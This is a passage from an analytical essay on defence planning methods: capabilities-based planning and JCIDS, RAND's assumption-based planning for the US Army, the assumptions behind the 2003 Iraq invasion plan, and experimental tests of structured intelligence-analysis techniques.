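In the second battle of Fallujah, late in 2004, Army and Marine units struggled to talk to each other. According to Mansouri and colleagues, the Army relied on radios while the Marines mainly used internet chat, and the two followed different rules for changing frequencies and codes. Davis's method should have been good at finding a need like this, because soldiers need to communicate in almost any war. JCIDS was too new to have caused the problem, but it was meant to solve problems of this kind.

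The Pentagon was adapting, but mostly through routes that avoided the new JCIDS process. In 2005 it created a separate, faster route for urgent needs, defined as those that could otherwise lead to deaths or mission failure. Pressing needs that did not qualify, such as the Army's network, still had to go through JCIDS. By 2008, officials at several combatant commands said that yearly budget adjustments were meeting more of their near-term needs.

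The services and the commands also planned for different time periods. GAO found that the services usually started from scenarios set well in the future, which led them to ask for next-generation weapons. The commands started from operations they might have to carry out soon. A method designed for distant uncertainty is little help to a commander who must fight this year with whatever is available, and JCIDS never had a good way to weigh one set of needs against the other.

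### Did the method delay attention to China?

Pietrucha argues that the 2001 review, by shifting planners' attention away from who the enemy was, allowed them to stop studying real enemies. They planned instead against a collection of weapons with no geography, allies or aims. Meanwhile, China spent 25 years preparing for a war with the United States in one particular region.

Pietrucha's main example is a short-range stealth fighter. A planner who asks only whether stealth is a useful capability will miss how much the fighter's value depends on where it is used. It would have been very useful in Europe in 1990, because NATO had plenty of airfields and had protected many of them against attack. Pietrucha considers Okinawa the only practical base for short-range fighters in a war with China, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. Distances in the Pacific are so large that range and payload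 matter more than stealth, so he would rather have bombers there.

The example is a good argument against the wording of the 2001 review but a poor one against Davis. His scenario space includes terrain, warning and the size of each side's forces, and one of his fifteen conflicts was a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Working through that case with the nearby airfields out of action would have shown the problem with short-range aircraft. The timing also weakens the example, because the two stealth fighters the United States had in service when Pietrucha wrote, the F-22 and the F-35, both came from programmes that began before 2001.

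Pietrucha contrasts capabilities-based planning with AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting the Soviet army in central Europe. The doctrine gave the Army a clear purpose and guided what it bought and how it trained. But he notes that the resulting force went on to fight Iraq in the desert during the Gulf War. Preparing for one specific enemy worked well there partly because the preparations also proved useful against another, which is close to what Davis meant when he called Cold War planning a trick.

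He also lists adversaries that American power failed to deter after 2001, including the Taliban, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. The list is very weak evidence about planning methods, because nobody knows what these adversaries would have done if the Pentagon had planned differently.

Pietrucha wants planners to concentrate on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. He accepts that these countries do not cover every danger, and notes that the United States was surprised at the start of the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War and Afghanistan. That history is as good a reason to prepare for enemies not on his list as it is to study likely enemies closely.

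Other critics had narrower complaints. Sharon Burke, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense, thought the approach gave officials an excuse to buy big weapons when they no longer knew who the enemy was. CSIS also cites Tony Balasevicius, who wanted to return to planning around threats because specific threats provide clear benchmarks. He has a point, since it is hard to know when planners have considered enough scenarios.

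None of these critics shows that attention to China came later than it would have under another method. Showing that would require comparing what the Pentagon studied and bought for a war in the Pacific before and after 2001. The comparison would also have to allow for two other explanations for a delay, which are that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took up money and attention and that, as Pietrucha complains, officials disliked talking in public about fighting China. The wording of the review may have made the subject easier to avoid, which is a plausible way for a planning method to do harm. CSIS, which defends the method, agrees that the review described it extraordinarily badly.

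### The idea and the bureaucracy

Much of the evidence points to the bureaucracy as the cause of the failures. The old requirements system, which planned against specific threats, had also let the services propose what they wanted and produced duplicate weapons that could not work together. Since these faults predate capabilities-based planning, the method is unlikely to have caused them. The more likely cause is the services' control over budgets and analysts, which stayed the same under both systems.

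It is harder to tell whether capabilities-based planning itself or JCIDS caused the slow approvals. JCIDS added documents and reviews that Davis had not asked for, and he had recommended simple models and quick comparisons. But considering more missions and more kinds of solution does involve more people, and each of them will want to comment.

Weaknesses in the idea itself also contributed to what happened to it. "Capability" was vague enough for almost any office to claim that it was following the new approach. The method also most favours purchases that help everybody a little, so it needs somebody with the authority to move money from one organisation to another. Davis could assume such a person when he drew up his scorecard, but at the Pentagon the only one was the Secretary.

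A government that prepared for AI emergencies this way would face the same difficulty, because the useful abilities would be spread across police forces, hospitals, regulators and cyber-security agencies with separate budgets.

The Pentagon adopted the vocabulary and paperwork of capabilities-based planning, but it never ranked its needs across missions and then moved money to match. Adoption without that step achieved little. Because the Pentagon never tried the full method, the evidence cannot show whether it would have produced better forces.

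### Abolition and the replacement

Mansouri and colleagues had suggested less drastic remedies. In their simulations, merging the two main documents cut the average from 852 days to 444, and wider use of Special Operations Command's faster process cut it to 309. They also warned that bypassing JCIDS could leave the services with equipment that did not work together. Patt and Greenwalt replied, in effect, that reform had already been tried, and counted at least ten failed attempts, according to Defense News' *Burn it down experts urge ditching sluggish Pentagon arms process* (2025).

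The new administration took their side. In April 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a review of JCIDS within 180 days. Sankar (2025), an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, wrote in a column praising Patt and Greenwalt that the review had finished months early and that a memo had ordered the end of JCIDS.

News reports dated this memo to 20 August 2025, but the copy on the department's website, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is stamped 7 November. The August date fits Sankar's account, because a first order in November would have missed the 180-day deadline, which fell in October. The posted copy also uses the name "Department of War", which President Trump authorised only in September, so it is probably a reissue of the August order under the new name, possibly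 with other changes. Many of the changes the memo ordered were due within 120 days, which would be 18 December 2025 counting from the August date or 7 March 2026 counting from the November one.

The memo, which carries the name of Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, returns most decisions about requirements to the individual services. The joint council stops approving their documents except where the law requires it, and the Joint Staff has 15 days and one round of comments to handle the rest. The council's new task is to draw up an annual ranked list of the most important "Key Operational Problems" facing the forces as a whole and the capability gaps behind them.

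A second body, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, takes problems from the top of the list and recommends what to spend on them. It can propose starting, changing or ending programmes. A new engineering office tests possible solutions in experiments with companies and the services, and reports which ones deserve money.

The money comes from a Joint Acceleration Reserve, which budget officials hold back from the department's total before the services divide the rest. Feinberg ordered the first reserve for the fiscal 2027 budget but did not say how large it should be.

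These changes address two of GAO's oldest complaints. Someone now has to rank the needs, and the highest-ranked ones can get money without a military service agreeing to provide it. In that respect the replacement is closer to Davis's method than JCIDS was, even though the department presented it as a break with the past.

It also gives up some of what JCIDS was for. If each service approves its own requirements, two services may again pursue overlapping programmes, as with Predator and Warrior, without needing approval from anyone outside them. The new board can change or stop a single service's programme, but under the memo this is an exception.

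A ranked list also works less well when events surprise the planner, because the top problems will be ones that senior officers already recognise, and most of the reserve will go to them. If officials define each problem around one expected war, the list could become a new set of point scenarios. The two leaders can add topics, and the commands can still submit urgent needs, which leaves some room for the unexpected. How much room depends on the size of the reserve and how much of it the leaders leave uncommitted.

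Feinberg told every part of the department to judge itself by whether it was speeding up delivery of capabilities for the most pressing problems. Faster delivery is easier to measure than robustness, provided the Joint Staff keeps better records than it did for JCIDS. But a service could meet that standard by quickly buying equipment that works in only one kind of war. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, so equipment bought with the first reserve has had almost no time to reach the forces.

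## Assumption-based planning in the US Army

Capabilities-based planning requires someone with authority to move money between organisations, and almost nobody at the Pentagon had it. Assumption-based planning is easier to start, because a small team can apply it to one organisation's existing plan. Researchers at RAND began developing it for the US Army in 1987.

### Planning thirty years ahead

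The Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which writes the official guidance on how the Army fights, was then working on Army 21, a project on how the Army might have to fight up to thirty years later. Its planners extended current trends to predict the most likely future and planned for that. In *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, Ben-Horin and Schwarz suggested projecting from current doctrine for only ten to fifteen years and comparing several contrasting visions of the years after that.

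James Dewar and Morlie Levin wanted a starting point that planners could examine directly, so they chose the assumptions behind the Army's current thinking. Two years later the Berlin Wall fell, and the Army's short-term plans became nearly as uncertain as its long-term ones. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) described the first use of their approach. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) set it out as a general method, and Dewar's 2002 book of the same name added lessons from later uses.

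The 1993 team accepted that planning for the most likely future works well if that future has at least a 50% chance of happening. They argued that in very uncertain times, the most likely future may be much less likely than that.

*Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, pointed out that Army officers already reasoned about assumptions when they prepared for a battle. A defending commander expects the enemy to come by a particular route. The staff identify other possible routes and keep watch at points along them. They also try to steer the enemy towards the expected route, and prepare a response in case the enemy comes another way. The five steps apply the same reasoning to plans that may cover decades.

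The main example below is an assumption about long-range weapons from the Army 21 work. The 1993 report takes it through the first four steps but gives no hedging actions for it, so those shown for the fifth step are illustrations based on the report's instructions.

### Step 1: find the assumptions

In assumption-based planning, an assumption is any claim about the future that an organisation's plans or current operations depend on, even if nobody doubts it. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which looks like a fact but is based on an indirect estimate.

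The team examined AirLand Battle-Future, a September 1990 draft that the Army intended as the successor to its AirLand Battle doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed the authors and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. To show that the authors were making this assumption, the team had to point out how much the concept relied on these weapons and that the documents contained nothing about what to do if the weapons failed.

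Statements that reflect a choice are the best clues to the world the planners expect. One example is "We will stress offensive operations," because another army might choose to defend. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is a weak clue, since hardly any army would aim for the opposite.

The usual mistake is to shorten the list of assumptions too early. The team agreed that 2,000 would be too many, but advised planners to keep doubtful ones until the second step, especially judgements that people inside the organisation had come to treat as facts. Some assumptions are politically awkward, such as the Army's belief that it would still exist as a separate service in fifteen years. The team suggested reviewing these occasionally, in private if necessary.

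### Step 2: pick out the load-bearing and vulnerable ones

The 1993 report called load-bearing assumptions "important", which was confusing, because a subject can matter a great deal even if a wrong assumption about it would not significantly change the plan. For example, the Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other nations, but it would operate the same way if it had to fight alone, so the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the Army would need a different way of operating without them.

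An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period, here 25 to 30 years. To find such events, the team used a version of the Delphi method, which collects experts' opinions in rounds so that no single person dominates. Sixteen people at RAND took part, almost half of them serving officers. They were asked to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. Each could ask up to ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's missions and how it fought.

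The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter. In the second round, everyone saw all the questions and chose ten again. In the third, they ranked their questions and explained how each related to the Army's way of fighting. Fourteen people finished. The team then compared the questions with the list of assumptions and chose four pairs to study further.

| Assumption in the Army's concept | Question that challenged it |
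|---|---|
| The Army will play a primary role in keeping the world stable | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will at least roughly match any enemy in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does another country have forces that could threaten the United States? |
| The concept will cover most of the Army's operations | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? |
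| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? |

The team admitted that they had no systematic procedure for matching events to assumptions. They also warned that analysts tend to predict what will happen, although this step requires them to consider everything that could happen. For example, the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed so unlikely that planners might well have ruled it out. Outsiders can be especially useful here because they are less attached to the organisation's expectations.

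### Step 3: set signposts

A signpost is an event or measurement that indicates an assumption is becoming more likely to fail. For the long-range weapons, the Army could watch for foreign demonstrations of technology that defeats precision guidance or stealth, and then for its adoption by armies. New weapons take a roughly predictable time to get from demonstration to service, so a demonstration would also help planners estimate how long they had. A war in which American weapons plainly failed would also be a signpost, but it would come very late.

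Political signposts were much harder to define. One group at an Army workshop imagined that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not prove this, and the team thought even interventions in three of the next four conflicts would leave room for doubt. Enemies may also create false signals. The team therefore recommended using several signposts for each assumption and assigning each one to an organisation able to watch it, such as an intelligence agency for foreign weapons.

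In *Tomorrow's Army*, Echevarria (1998) doubted that signposts would be clear enough when technology was changing quickly. His example was the period before the First World War, when military thinkers knew that modern guns had made open ground deadly but believed that heavy enough fire would let attackers cross it. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Japanese attacks succeeded when they had enough artillery and machine-gun support. Observers could reasonably conclude that the assumption was sound, and it still seemed sound in the first eight weeks on the Western Front.

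### Step 4: devise shaping actions

A shaping action is something done now to keep an assumption true, or to control how it fails. To protect its long-range weapons, the Army could pay for research into how an enemy might defeat precision guidance and stealth, and into ways of overcoming those defences. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that this idea was rather obvious, but thought the exercise was still useful because it showed how much the Army's doctrine depended on that research.

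Planners first have to decide whether they want the assumption to hold. The workshop group that studied an Army without its global role judged that world better than the present one, and listed actions that would help bring it about.

Planners also have to decide when to act. If an assumption is safe for at least 25 years and the action takes eight, they can wait 17 years. If it is safe for 20 years and the action takes 20, they must start today. A signpost lets them wait longer only if the warning will come early enough for them to finish the action before the assumption fails.

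An organisation can't control whether some of its assumptions hold. The Army, for instance, could do little to stop the United Nations from taking over its role. Acting too early can also backfire. The team thought that establishing diplomatic relations with Latvia before the Soviet Union showed serious signs of breaking up might have been counterproductive, even for a government that wanted the breakup.

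### Step 5: devise hedging actions

A hedging action is something planners do now to be ready if an assumption fails. Dewar explains how it differs from a shaping action with the example of a car that has been giving trouble before a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

The team recommended describing a world in which the assumption has already failed, working out how the organisation would operate there, and then identifying what it would need to start today. For the long-range weapons, planners might imagine a war in which enemy defences stop most American missiles. The Army could no longer weaken the enemy from a distance and would have to fight at closer range, probably with heavier losses. Hedging actions might include keeping more units trained for close combat and holding exercises in which the missiles don't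 work.

The workshop's most detailed response was for an Army that had lost its global role. The participants divided it into a combat force of three to five divisions for use abroad, a large reserve for emergencies and training programmes at home, and an active force that would train the reserves. Officers would rotate among all three.

This is the most laborious step, and the number of imagined worlds can easily become unmanageable. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations. The team considered each failure separately, except where a combination clearly needed attention. They noted that business planners found more than six worlds unwieldy.

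Considering failures separately is practical, but assumptions often fail together. The team's example was the break-up of the Soviet Union, which undermined assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO at the same time. Planners could group assumptions that the same event could break, which would cover the most dangerous combinations without having to consider a thousand possible worlds.

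Hedging can also interfere with shaping. Someone facing a wild animal may be safest standing still and looking fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Echevarria observed that the two also compete for money. European armies before 1914 spent heavily on better artillery to help infantry cross open ground. This shaping action left little money for new ways of moving troops through enemy defences, which would have been a useful hedge.

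### What the method leaves out

Dewar and colleagues designed the method to improve existing plans, and said that its results are not a plan in themselves. They deliberately left out what the organisation should do if every assumption holds, because they feared that detailed preparations for the future the planners expected would distract people from the alternatives. They also argued that this case matters less the further ahead one looks. If a plan depends on twenty independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 36%. An organisation still needs somebody to plan for the case in which they all hold.

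The existing plan must also contain real choices, because the choices planners make within a budget are the best evidence of what they believe. The team learned this when they tried the method on an early version of the Army Modernization Memorandum, a strategy for buying equipment. Officials had ranked every worthwhile project without considering the cost. The team found only very general assumptions, because the list included something for almost any future. They thought the memorandum was suitable for the method only after officials had cut it to fit a budget and reviewed it.

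Dewar expected the method to add little in stable times, when organisations have fewer vulnerable assumptions. The 1993 team also doubted that it would suit every business. They had designed it for national security, where planners try hard to avoid failure, whereas a company may accept a high risk of failure in return for a large profit.

### Assumptions nobody knows they hold

The main objection to the method is that people cannot list assumptions they don't know they are making. Echevarria considered the method much better than extending trends, but he called identifying assumptions "at best a solipsistic process" because it depends on how willing people are to criticise their own thinking.

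RAND's most thorough attempt to deal with the problem was a study of Force XXI, the Army's concept for operations in the early 21st century. In 1995 Major General John Ellerson, the Army's director of strategy, plans and policy, asked RAND to test how well the concept would stand up to changes over the next 15 to 20 years.

Dewar, Isaacson and Leed noticed that the main document used the word "will" more than 470 times, both for what the world would be like and for what the Army would do. The team searched for the word and separated the assumptions from the actions. Then they tried to join each assumption to an action with "therefore". An action that they could not join to any assumption suggested a hidden one.

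For example, the document called for better ways to prevent soldiers from killing their own side but gave no clear reason. The team inferred that the authors expected friend and foe to become harder to tell apart on a thinly populated battlefield, and the public to become less tolerant of casualties.

The team found 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions in this way and from their general reading. The Army sent the list to 36 of its planning units and asked what was missing. Thirty replied and suggested about three dozen more implicit assumptions, including that the Army would be able to afford Force XXI.

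Dewar recommends in his book that organisations check successful old plans as well as new ones, because they forget the assumptions behind plans that worked. He also notes that a plan can create new assumptions. For example, a company that responds to a competitor by investing in novel machinery may not notice that it now depends on stable interest rates.

These techniques reduce the problem but cannot remove it. Matching actions to assumptions works only when planners have written down an action. If a hidden assumption leads them to leave something out, the document may contain no trace of that assumption. An outsider might notice the gap, but the 30 units that replied about Force XXI all belonged to the Army.

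People with similar backgrounds may also agree too readily. The Force XXI document stated that Asia would require more attention than any other region. Most of the Army planners who commented disagreed, and the RAND team recommended removing the statement. Two decades later, Pietrucha complained that the United States had paid too little attention to China. The Army's largest wars in the years between, in Afghanistan and Iraq, were also in Asia, so the statement may have deserved more consideration than most of the planners gave it.

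### Who used it, and what changed

The clearest change to a plan that Dewar reports came from the Army 21 work. In his 2002 book, he says the team found a hidden assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and that the Army then changed the proposed doctrine to address the importance of that lead. Dewar is describing the results of a method he developed, and he quotes neither version of the doctrine. He dates the discovery to 1987, although the draft examined in the 1993 report was from September 1990. He may have given the year the project began. Even if the wording changed, the passage doesn't show that the Army spent more on protecting the weapons.

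The Force XXI study is better documented, but it covered only the first two steps. Its main finding was that the Army had not prepared well enough for "operations other than war", which included peacekeeping and long guerrilla campaigns. Force XXI assumed that the Army could always force an enemy to fight, that the enemy would have a clear centre to attack, and that ordinary military means could achieve well-defined goals. Army reviewers said these assumptions would not hold in such operations.

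The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan later showed how serious this weakness was. The Army already knew about the problem, so the study mostly confirmed an existing concern. The team left the signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions to the Army's strategic planners, so the study contains a good warning but does not report any resulting change in forces or training.

The method spread within the Army. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed described it as the backbone of a redesign of the Army's long-range planning system, and Echevarria reported that some branches used a variant called Decision-Based Planning. By 2002, according to Dewar, planners had applied the method in all four US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a water district, universities and private companies. RAND researchers also considered new uses. In *A Methodology for Developing Army Acquisition Strategies for an Uncertain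 Future*, Peters proposed adapting it to the Army's equipment purchases. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues asked whether it could improve debate about terrorism.

This shows that planners were interested in the method, but not that their plans improved. Many of the applications were confidential, and Dewar's account of them is mostly a testimonial. He describes one manufacturer whose plans, late in 2000, seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback when the RAND team mentioned this, and agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell while the company was still working on this. Dewar says the company was not entirely surprised, though it was not entirely prepared.

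Neither the 1993 report nor Dewar's 2002 account of the method's record includes a controlled evaluation of all five steps. Dewar and colleagues wrote that following one plan over time could not prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan ran alongside it. They proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful, and called it a success by that standard. Planners may well find a method useful because it improves their discussions, even if it doesn't change their decisions.

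## The 2003 Iraq war plan and tests of assumption-checking

The American plan for the invasion of Iraq is a rough test of whether writing assumptions down is enough. Planners at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, wrote down their main assumptions seven months before the March 2003 invasion, although they did not follow the five steps of assumption-based planning. Several of these assumptions failed within weeks of the invasion.

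### What the planners wrote down

The assumptions appear in slides prepared for General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, who briefed President Bush and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during 2002. Battle and Blanton (2007), of the National Security Archive in Washington, published the declassified slides in *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*. One slide from 15 August, headed "Key Planning Assumptions", stated that a credible provisional government would exist before the war began, that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight American forces, and that the regime had some capability in weapons of mass destruction.

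Another slide showed American ground forces falling from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, by December 2006. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* reports that the slide's title called the figures "notional", so they were probably an illustration rather than a firm forecast. Some officials hoped to leave much faster. RAND's *After Saddam* (2008), a study of the planning by Nora Bensahel, Olga Oliker and colleagues, reports that the administration intended to have only 30,000 to 40,000 troops in Iraq by the autumn of 2003.

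The actual numbers come from the Congressional Research Service's *Troop Levels in the Afghan and Iraq Wars, FY2001-FY2012* (2009), which gives yearly averages for troops inside Iraq.

| Date | Projected US troops | Actual yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2003 | 30,000–40,000 | 130,600 (October 2003 to September 2004) |
| December 2006 | 5,000 | 148,300 (October 2006 to September 2007) |

The second average includes part of the "surge" that Bush announced in January 2007, but the average for the year before was already 141,100.

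Blanton called the assumptions delusions, including the idea that the period after the fighting would last "months". The criticism of "months" is a little unfair, because the troop slide covered almost four years and the slides also gave the period's length as "unknown". In his memoirs, Franks recalled telling Bush in December 2001 that it would take years.

### What became of each assumption

RAND found several more assumptions in officials' statements and in later versions of the plan. The table combines them with those on the slides.

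| Assumption | Who doubted it | Preparation for its failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible Iraqi government would be ready to take over | State Department and CIA officials, who thought a government of exiles would lack support in Iraq | None; the United States had not planned to govern Iraq | The United States and Britain ran the country until June 2004 |
| Iraqi soldiers, police and ministries would keep working | Some planners at the land forces' headquarters | Advisers for the ministries, but no substitute for the police | Soldiers and police dispersed, and the ministries could not run the country |
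| American troop numbers could fall quickly | General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, and several planning staffs | More troops were due to arrive, but leaders stopped them | Numbers stayed high for years |
| Iraqis would welcome American forces | Planners at the land forces' headquarters, who discussed a possible insurgency | None; the discussion changed no plans | An insurgency began in May 2003 |
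| Roads, power and oil facilities would survive the war | Not recorded | Limits on bombing and special protection for oil fields | Looters did the damage that the bombing had avoided |
| Many people would flee or go hungry | Not recorded | Detailed relief plans for several scenarios | The crisis did not happen |

RAND describes no signposts for any of these assumptions, though some would have been easy to set. For example, commanders could have agreed to report each day whether Iraqi police were at work in each captured city, and decided beforehand what to do if the police had gone.

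Humanitarian relief was the only part of the aftermath for which the government prepared thoroughly. An interagency team began meeting in the autumn of 2002 and worked with international organisations and charities on a range of scenarios. The government could evidently plan for several futures when its leaders accepted that things might go badly. The humanitarian crisis never came, partly because the war was too short to do much damage to supply networks. Planners in 2002 could not have known that the warnings about disorder would prove right and those about hunger wrong. RAND accepts that the optimistic assumptions were no less reasonable than many gloomier ones, but it criticises officials for preparing for only one outcome.

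### Why the warnings did not change the plan

RAND's account describes many people who challenged the war plan's assumptions, though it calls those assumptions "unchallenged". The process did not require the people in charge to answer these challenges.

The most precise warning came from inside the military. Early in 2003, staff at the land forces' headquarters formed a red team, a group that looks for ways a plan could fail. By mid-February some of them had concluded that the invasion would work against its own strategic aims. It was designed to break the regime's control over the country, but it would leave American forces in the wrong places to restore order. They expected crime, attacks by former members of the regime and an influx of terrorists. They recommended planning how to control the borders, deciding which sites to protect first and setting aside forces to regain control.

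Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the land forces, heard this assessment and left the plan for the fighting unchanged. He had too few troops to defeat the Iraqi army and secure the country at the same time. He considered the army the greater immediate threat, so he accepted more risk after the battle than during it. This was a defensible decision with the forces he had. The staff disagreed about how serious the problem was, and after the February briefing nobody was willing to raise it with him again.

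McKiernan approved a separate plan for the aftermath, called ECLIPSE II, in case the war did not end as expected. The plan might have served as a hedge, but it assumed that Iraqi officials would keep running local services, which was one of the assumptions it should have protected against. The planners also assumed there would be an effective local police force when they estimated how many brigades they would need to keep order. They fitted that estimate to the units already in the region, without first asking how many the task required. The final draft for coordination is dated 12 April, three days after Baghdad fell.

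The original war plan contained a better hedge. In August 2002, Franks had warned Bush and the National Security Council about "catastrophic success", meaning that the regime might collapse so fast that lawlessness followed. Under his plan, troops would keep arriving after the main fighting, perhaps up to a total of 250,000, until the plan's final objectives had been met. But when American forces entered Baghdad, Franks and Rumsfeld halted the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements without consulting the planning staffs, who had counted on those troops. The two men treated the fall of the capital as evidence that they needed fewer soldiers, just as the police were disappearing and looting was starting.

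Estimates of the soldiers needed after the invasion were far higher than the number sent. At Kosovo's ratio of about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, Iraq's 25 million people would have needed roughly 500,000. This is a crude guide, because the right number depends on how much resistance the soldiers face and how well the police work. Shinseki, who had served in the Balkans, told the Senate in February 2003 that the task would take several hundred thousand. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told the House Budget Committee that he found it hard to imagine needing more troops to stabilise Iraq than to conquer it.

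RAND gives several reasons why such doubts had little effect. People who favoured the war tended to say the aftermath would be manageable, while opponents said it would not. Once Bush had decided to invade, an official who worried about the aftermath could seem to be trying to obstruct the policy. The quick replacement of the Taliban government in Afghanistan had also made a short transition in Iraq seem plausible.

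Nobody was clearly responsible for postwar Iraq. Franks wrote that Washington should handle the day after the war while he handled the war. Civilian agencies had no standing organisation able to take over a country. At a meeting in February 2003, officials from every agency involved in reconstruction discussed who would keep order in Iraq and left without an answer. The Pentagon's reconstruction office had opened only eight weeks before the invasion. Its staff first saw the war plans shortly before the fighting started. They then learned that most troops would drive straight to Baghdad, which made many of the office's own plans useless.

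Secrecy made all this worse. One of the slides published by Battle and Blanton describes the planning as "limited to a very small group". At the land forces' headquarters, only one officer below the rank of general could see the main plan in the first months, and wider access came in October 2002. After the war, the British government gave a diplomatic reason for keeping quiet, saying that open planning for the aftermath would have made an invasion look inevitable while the government was still seeking a peaceful solution. Dewar's team had warned that hedging can interfere with shaping, and this is a good example.

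RAND's account has limits. The Army paid for the study, several of its authors had worked for the occupation authority, and many interviewees remained anonymous. Its description of Franks's early briefings relies heavily on his memoirs. The research was finished in September 2004, when it was already clear which warnings had come true. Even so, the slides and plans date from before the invasion, and they show that Central Command had recorded its main assumptions and that leaders had discussed how the plan could go wrong.

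Writing the assumptions down was therefore not enough. The later steps of assumption-based planning would have required planners to set a signpost for the police and prepare a hedge that did not rely on them. Applying the full method might have made the reinforcements harder to cancel by recording their purpose, but it could not have stopped two leaders who had the authority to cancel them and believed that the war was nearly won.

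### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

The mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction led American intelligence agencies to expand their use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. In a "key assumptions check", analysts list the assumptions their judgement depends on and question each one, much as in the first two steps of Dewar's method. They also regularly review lists of observable events, called "indicators", which work like signposts. The common techniques have no equivalent of shaping and hedging actions, since intelligence analysts don't write the plans.

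The agencies adopted these techniques without finding out whether they worked. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods and found no agency that routinely measured their effect on the quality of analysis. Many analysts considered the techniques too slow for work with short deadlines.

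In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 finished intelligence reports. Only a minority used structured techniques, and those reports generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. This is encouraging for planners, because the Iraq plan considered too few outcomes, but the techniques may not explain the difference. Analysts were not assigned to them at random, and those who used them may have been more careful or had more time, so they might have considered more outcomes anyway. The review did not measure whether the judgements were correct, and some of the reports that used the techniques still left key assumptions unclear.

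Artner and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In a study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, structured testing of hypotheses greatly improved accuracy in one experiment with military analysts and had little effect in another. In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Intelligence agencies reply that they use scenarios to describe several possible futures, not to predict one. Capabilities-based planners use scenarios the same way, so Tetlock's finding is a stronger warning for anyone who treats a vivid scenario as a forecast.

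Research on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the group's view, bears more directly on the Iraq case. It found that they do not necessarily make a group re-examine its assumptions and sometimes make it more confident in its existing view. An organisation that appoints a red team and then carries on as before may also become more confident without having re-examined its assumptions.

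### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses more often than most other techniques. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks each cell where the evidence is inconsistent with the explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

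In a 2004 MITRE Corporation experiment, the technique reduced this bias only in people with no background in intelligence. A later paper reported the same pattern among 24 people. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with, so they had less to correct.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who averaged 14 months in the job. They gave a randomly chosen half a half-day of training in the technique. All 50 analysts then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts were told each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as his language, and how common each was in every tribe. The researchers calculated that the best answer was a tribe with a 46% probability, ahead of the largest tribe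 at 31%.

| Result | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how useful each piece was for telling the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Training made the analysts more thorough but hardly more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The technique has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with, which may be why so few of the trained analysts used the population figures. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, so it does not prove that the technique is useless.

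The trained analysts did not always follow the method they had learned, either. Only five of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the method requires. Nine were inconsistent in reaching their final conclusion, compared with none of the 16 untrained analysts whom the researchers could assess on this point.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts in the same experiment gave to the four tribes. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more, and marginally less accurate. Because both papers describe the same 50 people, they count as one test of the technique. A newer study, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), also found no evidence that the technique improves probability judgements.

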